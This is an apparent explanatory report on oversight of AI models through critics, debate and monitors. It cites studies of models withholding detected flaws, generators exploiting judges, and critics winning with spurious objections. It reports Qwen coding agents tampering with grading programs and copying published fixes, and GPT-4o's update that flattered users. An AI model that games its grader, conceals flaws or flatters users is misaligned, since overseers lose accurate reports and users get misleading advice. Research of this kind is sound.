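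A critic that detects a flaw helps an evaluator only if it states the flaw. To find out how much a model leaves unstated, Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both, and they kept the one whose valid criticism a person judged less serious. If the critiques expressed everything behind the ratings, the two methods should choose equally good summaries.

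Choosing summaries by rating gave better results than choosing them by critique. The gap was about the same across five models of increasing ability, so there was no sign that more capable models would close it. Ratings also worked better on satisfiability problems, while critiques worked better on addition and a reading test.

Some of the difference may not come from concealed flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might rate a summary as poor because it recognises the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any flaw in the summary itself. But if a critic does detect flaws that it never mentions, training on the assisted verdicts will leave those flaws uncorrected, and could make them more common if they make an output look better.

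More capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues warned that this trend might not hold under reinforcement learning, which they had not used.

### OpenAI's bug-finding critic

OpenAI later trained a critic with reinforcement learning and tested it on the kind of work ChatGPT does for users. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had missed it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model.

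CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower detection rate mainly to their shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

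People had already caught all of those natural errors, because the researchers had no other way to know about them. The result therefore does not show how well CriticGPT finds the bugs that people miss, which are the ones a developer most needs help with. The inserted bugs were harder to spot, but they differed from the mistakes models naturally make.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by searching through many possible critiques and giving more or less weight to length, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

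False alarms matter most when real bugs are rare. Suppose one program in ten has a serious bug, and a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 programs, the critic would flag eight faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an evaluator who believed every report would reject more sound programs than faulty ones.

People can filter out some of the false reports. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft deleted many of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Compared with reviews by contractors working alone, they were more comprehensive but contained more invented bugs.

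McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one labeller had already rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said it had found something that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the critic chose which answers people reviewed with critiques, and its arguments may have swayed them.

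Nobody trained a generator on the improved reviews, because training once with the critic and once without it would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They say it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent errors of its own. A generator could learn to exploit these errors just as it exploits a person's.

A critic can also persuade an evaluator to reject a bad output for the wrong reason. The verdict is correct, but the same critic may lead the evaluator to reject good outputs elsewhere. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. One part of the collection contains arguments that correctly judge whether a program is faulty but misidentify the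 errors. A test that scored only verdicts would count these arguments as correct.

### Training against a critic whose objections can be checked

If an outside check can settle each objection, a false alarm need not lower the generator's reward. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, uses such a check in training. The generator writes an output, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and a validator checks that claim. The critic earns a reward if the objection is correct, and otherwise the generator does.

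One objection can be enough because an output is acceptable only if it meets every requirement. Let $R(y,c)$ be 1 if output $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. The output is acceptable when

$$\min_{c} R(y,c) = 1$$

A perfect critic would always name a requirement that the output fails, if there were one, so if its objection proved wrong, the output would have to be faultless. Real critics are imperfect, but they do not have to be very good to beat checking at random. In one experiment, trained models wrote biographies with about 27 factual claims each, about three of them wrong, so checking one claim at random would find a mistake only 11% of the time.

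In this experiment the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using about 77,000 checks. An earlier method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks. A third method, which used a fixed reward model and no checks during training, reached 72.3%.

The critic had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the generator soon learned to avoid its usual objections and got a high share of its claims right by writing fewer of them. A smaller model made 19.6 correct claims per biography before training, 17.8 after training against the frozen critic, and 21.6 after training against a learning critic. The validator mattered even more, since replacing its verdicts with random ones left the share of correct claims slightly lower than before training.

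The gains were smaller for programming, where the critic proposed test cases. *RLAC* raised average benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another, while ordinary training on test results reached 52.3 and 55.9. *RLAC* also used a tenth as many problems and ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.9 million.

With this method, the evaluator has to judge one specific claim about an output instead of the whole output. This works for claims that can be checked, such as a date in a biography or the result of running a program. It is less clear who could settle the objection that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption.

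### The theory of debate

Debate is meant to make such objections easier to settle by letting the other side answer them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two models argue before a judge, one for an answer and the other against it, and each earns a reward for winning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer model traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a library. The programmer model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

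Each exchange narrows the dispute. If every round halved it, a disagreement about a million steps would narrow to one step in 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can in principle correctly decide much harder problems by following such a debate than by working alone. Their proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Without that assumption, a debater can win with an argument too complex for anyone to check. Suppose the argument supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The opponent may know that something is wrong, but if it has to pick one subclaim to dispute, it has only a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge cannot accept the opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this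 the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and it appeared in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by having debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, so debate would save little of the work it was meant to save.

In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, one model (the prover) divides its argument into subclaims. Its opponent (the estimator) assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the flaw in the argument. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that subclaim.

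In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% probability of being true. The prover can object that one of these figures is too low, but it does not know which subclaim is false. Whichever one it picks is true 99% of the time, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing on average. The estimates still cast doubt on the conclusion, because if it depends on all 100 subclaims and they are independent, the argument holds only 37% of the time.

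Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can win on average against a prover that argues for something false, using about as much computing power as the prover does. However, the protocol also rejects some true arguments. If nobody can be more than 99% sure of each step, a correct proof that needs all 100 of its steps looks as doubtful as an incorrect one. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. An argument that needs any 80 of 100 tests to be reliable is much more stable. If each test has a 99% chance of being reliable, the argument holds at least 95% of the time, however the failures are correlated.

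An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given others. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The theorem assumes that human judgement is right about the small questions at the end. It describes strategies that neither debater can much improve on, and real training may not find them.

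### Trials of debate

The first trial of debate used a toy problem in which debaters revealed parts of an image to a judge who could not see all of it. Most later trials with people used QuALITY, the reading test used in the study of misled evaluators. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the results of these trials depend heavily on whether the judge could read the passage.

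**When the judge cannot see the text.** Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the text from the judge but let the debaters quote from it. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which they hear only one model arguing for its answer. The debaters' skill also mattered. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Michael and colleagues found a benefit with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

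Debate helps less when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that when human judges could read the passage, neither one nor two rounds of debate between people made them significantly more accurate. A 2024 study, also led by Kenton, used models as both debaters and judges on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy.

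In the first kind of trial, where the judge has not read the story, debate may help mostly by supplying evidence. The judge learns something from any accurate quotation, even without following the argument about it. This helps evaluators who have seen too little of the material, but not those who can see a whole program and do not understand it.

In some trials that compared debate with consultancy, the researchers assigned the consultant a side, so it often had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Debate can get better results than this form of consultancy without improving on a model that argues for its own answer.

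### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal avoided both problems. In their debates, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic, run on the same model, chooses whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the task, the solution and both sides' arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check.

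They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41%.

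| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points; +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
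| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judges' false-positive rate (wrong solutions approved) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false-negative rate hardly changed. A proposer's explanation made judges more willing to agree with any solution, right or wrong, but a critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In principle, fewer false positives should help training, since these are the errors that a generator can learn to exploit.

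Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that all three successful pairings met and both unsuccessful ones failed.

**Debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does.** Debate achieved nothing in two pairings. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse at this than a judge who saw only the solution, and with the smaller Qwen models it was 0.7 points better, within the margin of error. In every pairing, including these two, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so having judging be easier than solving is not enough.

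**The judge has to check what the critic claims.** Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the evidence themselves. In debates, these judges did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The rate for Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Both judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were a witness's opinion, although they could have tested it.

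Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the study cannot separate their effects. Both may simply reflect how capable the models are, since the three successful pairings were the most capable. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and they call the first condition a well-supported hypothesis. A developer who has some examples with known answers can at least test for both conditions beforehand.

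In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, one independent critique therefore provides most of the benefit of a full debate with less computing power. In the programming experiments, a second consultant did not help as much as the critic, so the critic's benefit did not come merely from using more computing power.

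In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdicts, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used them directly. A separate judge matters when the critic might be trying to win, but nobody trained the critic to win in these trials.

### Wider gaps in ability

An evaluator may cope with a slightly stronger model but fail with a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how quickly oversight fails as the gap in general ability grows, using four games in which one model oversees another. The gap is measured in Elo points, a scale taken from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten of every eleven contests.

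Engels and colleagues considered *nested* oversight, which resembles recursive reward modelling. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees one stronger still. Dividing a large gap in capability into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If four steps each work 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. They therefore looked for the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

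For a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

These are predictions from curves fitted to games, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. Debate did best by a wide margin, but even in debate the overseer would fail almost half the time.

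### Debate during training

A method that improves labels may still fail in training, because the generator adapts to the judge and the critic may adapt too. Radhakrishnan in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues in 2024 made early attempts to train debaters. They gave the debaters fixed answers to defend and focused on whether the judge became more accurate. In 2026, Gould and colleagues used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training. Critics improved accuracy, but optimising them to win added little.

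In the most direct test, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if it approved six times, the solution earned a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress.

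Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the right answers. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability could matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions, so some of the stability over a given number of steps may come from slower training.

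Debate was also more robust to a weaker judge. Without a critic, the generator exploited such a judge sooner. When there was a critic, letting the generator answer the critique in an additional round compensated for the judge's weakness. Rebuttals therefore helped in training, although they had made no difference when Elasky and colleagues only labelled answers.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, the judge favoured long arguments, so critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions receive the same low reward, so the generator learns nothing. Wells and colleagues found similar behaviour in another 2026 experiment on mathematics, where the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

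Kenton and colleagues stopped the critic from exploiting the judge by penalising critiques above a word limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricted it in some way. But a 150-word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated flaw, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. They also used correct answers to train the critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, and they suspect this was because the judge was too inconsistent and too hard to persuade.

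## Evidence from production training and deployed systems

Companies that train models for sale run into the same problems as experimenters but publish less about them. Their reports can show that a failure happens in a real product with many users, but they are weaker evidence of its cause, because a company usually changes the data, the rewards and the model at once and seldom trains a second version with one of the changes left out. The company is also describing its own product, so its account may be biased. Two reports are still detailed enough to learn from, one about coding agents at Alibaba and the other about a ChatGPT update that OpenAI began to withdraw after three days.

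### Exercises with faulty tests

*The Verification Horizon* argues that users can rarely state everything they want. It also describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trains its coding agents. The team builds software repair tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the code as it was before the change and has to make it pass the tests that came with the change. The team checks that these tests fail on the old code and pass on the original developer's repair. This excludes tests that accept everything or reject everything, but the remaining tests can still require something that the instructions never mention.

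The team built a model judge to find such exercises by exploring the code, running commands and reading the tests. On exercises people had already labelled, its F1 score was about 91% for deciding whether the instructions were clear, but only about 81% for deciding whether the tests matched the instructions, even when it could see the original repair.

Faulty exercises were much more common among those that one of the team's models never solved, so a developer who assumes that unsolved exercises are merely difficult may keep training on wrong verdicts. Training on the filtered exercises improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

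Published benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 repair exercises. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 exercises that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 exercises, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the exercises that models usually passed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass tests that a good engineer would fail.

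### Passing the tests by looking up the answer

Tests check the repaired code but not how the agent arrived at it. The Qwen team automatically reviewed the agent's recorded actions for shortcuts. Overall, 60.0% of the agent's attempts at the training exercises passed. The agent retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. It tampered with the grading program in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41.5% of those passed.

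The team had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off internet access for exercises that did not need it. It takes the low pass rate after tampering as a sign that these precautions worked. But the rate may also be low because agents tamper mostly when they are stuck on difficult exercises.

Looking up a published repair is a fault here because the agent is supposed to learn to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet, although a sensible engineer would look it up too. Tests cannot detect the shortcut because the copied repair is correct. Christiano's example of the copied painting has the same problem and the same remedy, which is to inspect a record of what the model looked at.

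The team added a monitor that reads the commands, web requests and opened files from each attempt. If it finds a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original pull request, it lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and those that recur go onto the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, an average of 28.57% of attempts both passed the tests and triggered the monitor after training without monitoring, compared with 0.56% after training with it.

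| Benchmark (% of attempts, without → with monitor) | Passed and flagged | Passed and not flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4 → 0.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8 → 0.8 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6 → 0.1 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 28.6 → 0.6 | 40.2 → 60.5 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, and a developer without a monitor would see only that sum. By that measure, the model that took more shortcuts was almost eight points better.

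According to the paper's introduction, the task filter and the monitor together produced this improvement. But the comparison is between training with and without the monitor, so it does not show what the filter contributed.

The monitor used in training also produced the measurements. If an agent cheats in a way the monitor does not detect, the attempt counts as clean, and training against the monitor rewards such attempts. Regular updates to the monitor reduce this risk, but the results would be more convincing if people, or a second monitor not used in training, had graded the final agents. The rise in clean passes may also overstate the gain in skill, because the table counts an attempt as a failure if the agent looked up a repair, even though the agent might have been able to write it unaided.

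In the run without a monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate could stay high, so that fixed reward stopped working. The team concludes more generally that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model becomes more capable, but supporting that claim would require comparing a frozen monitor with an updated one, which the team did not do.

*RLAC* made such a comparison, and the generator learned to avoid a frozen critic's usual objections. But a program that grades decimal sums exactly has no errors to exploit, however capable the generator becomes. The team's claim is plausible for rewards that leave out part of what the developer wants, as most rewards for software do.

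### Grading web pages, conversations and whole programs

A web page can pass its tests and still look wrong, so the Qwen team first used a model judge, giving it the code, some screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items. The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, which can hide many wrong verdicts, while training uses the verdict on each output.

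When the team trained agents on judges that only inspected code and screenshots, the agents wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that tries out the page. A planning model lists actions such as clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recorded results. Agents trained on this judge did better on test tasks, and their code did not keep growing.

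In another trial, the team sampled four attempts per task, kept the one this judge scored highest and trained a model on the selected attempts. The model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. Some of that gain could come from the extra training rather than from selecting attempts by the judge's scores.

For everyday programming, the evaluators were senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their own work and gave no ratings. A model read 125,528 of their conversations and labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous reply. For example, telling the assistant to undo a change counts as negative. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

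Deleting the passages the engineers had rejected and imitating the rest gave an average score of 37.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for imitating everything. A method that also pushed the agent away from the rejected passages did better, scoring 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation.

The hardest work to grade was whole programs written from a description. The team graded them with an agent that turns the description into a checklist and then inspects the program. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program's faults before grading it, or argued that a failed test did not matter. Rewriting the agent's instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%. A longer list of rules then lowered the rate to 59.6%.

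Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four models the team tried in this role, but the programs it rated good enough to train on averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original projects' tests.

In a separate trial, an in-house evaluator model selected 9,139 programs for training, and a generator trained on them scored 23.5. A generator trained on the same number of randomly chosen programs scored 21.6, and one trained for longer on all 19,050 programs scored 24.8. Selection therefore helped when the amount of data was fixed, but a developer who could train on all the programs did not need it.

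### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An engineer can run the assistant's code to see whether it works. But someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out whether it was good, and may approve of it because it is pleasant to read.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

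OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had changed. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

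Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect when combined. Suppose the main reward takes three points off a flattering answer, and two new changes each add two points. Flattery still loses a point with either change alone, but it gains a point with both, so training favours it.

OpenAI presents this account as an early assessment. It considers user feedback a likely contributor because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but its post does not describe a training run that removed only this reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model trained partly on user approval can become sycophantic in a product used by millions, but weaker evidence of how much user feedback contributed.

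Several checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of their impressions alone. It launched the update because the users' response was positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

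The trial with users was not an independent check, because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also part of the training reward. The other measures were side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win users' approval should do well in a test of users' approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were looking for something else, which may be why they noticed a problem that did not show up in the numbers.

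OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer some updates to volunteers first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* concedes that the training for the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

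Users and paid raters make different mistakes. Users know what they wanted, and some later learn whether the advice worked, but they usually rate the answer before they can find out. They are also often judging a reply to their own opinions or plans. Paid raters have less at stake and can follow written rules, which a developer can revise, but they have to guess what the user needed and are often in a hurry.

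The preference data discussed earlier fits this contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation of invalid moral or interpersonal claims much more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but this does not prove that users are easier to flatter than crowdworkers.

The Qwen team's engineers also judged replies to their own requests, and the team reports clear gains from their feedback. Most of the engineers' non-neutral messages were complaints, often about code that did not work. The team evaluated the resulting agents with tests rather than asking the same engineers whether they liked them.

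### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Experts who can judge each piece of work may still fall behind because there is so much of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

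Lean, the proof-checking program, can do part of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases because of problems with the proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae says outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

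The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. He argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have surfaced. The strength of this argument depends on how closely anyone has read the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of them in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

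Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the result, since model judges in experiments often rejected correct answers to hard problems.

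Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how much readers should trust the unformalised results. Suppose a model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. A filter that accepts 95% of the right proofs and 2% of the wrong ones would accept 380 right proofs and 72 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged the model to offer wrong proofs, because it asked for a full solution even to open problems.

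A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the logical steps, but somebody still has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. This became an issue with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, Lean has verified the result but not the 166-page argument that people were trying to understand. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems.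 Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the written proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve, and this time involved outside experts earlier. Inc. Russia reported that three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis, would coordinate the checking. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version at once.

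OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has not published the proof because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct. If developers wanted to train a model on proofs like this, a Lean check could supply a reward within hours or days, while the committee's verdict might arrive after they had trained the next model.
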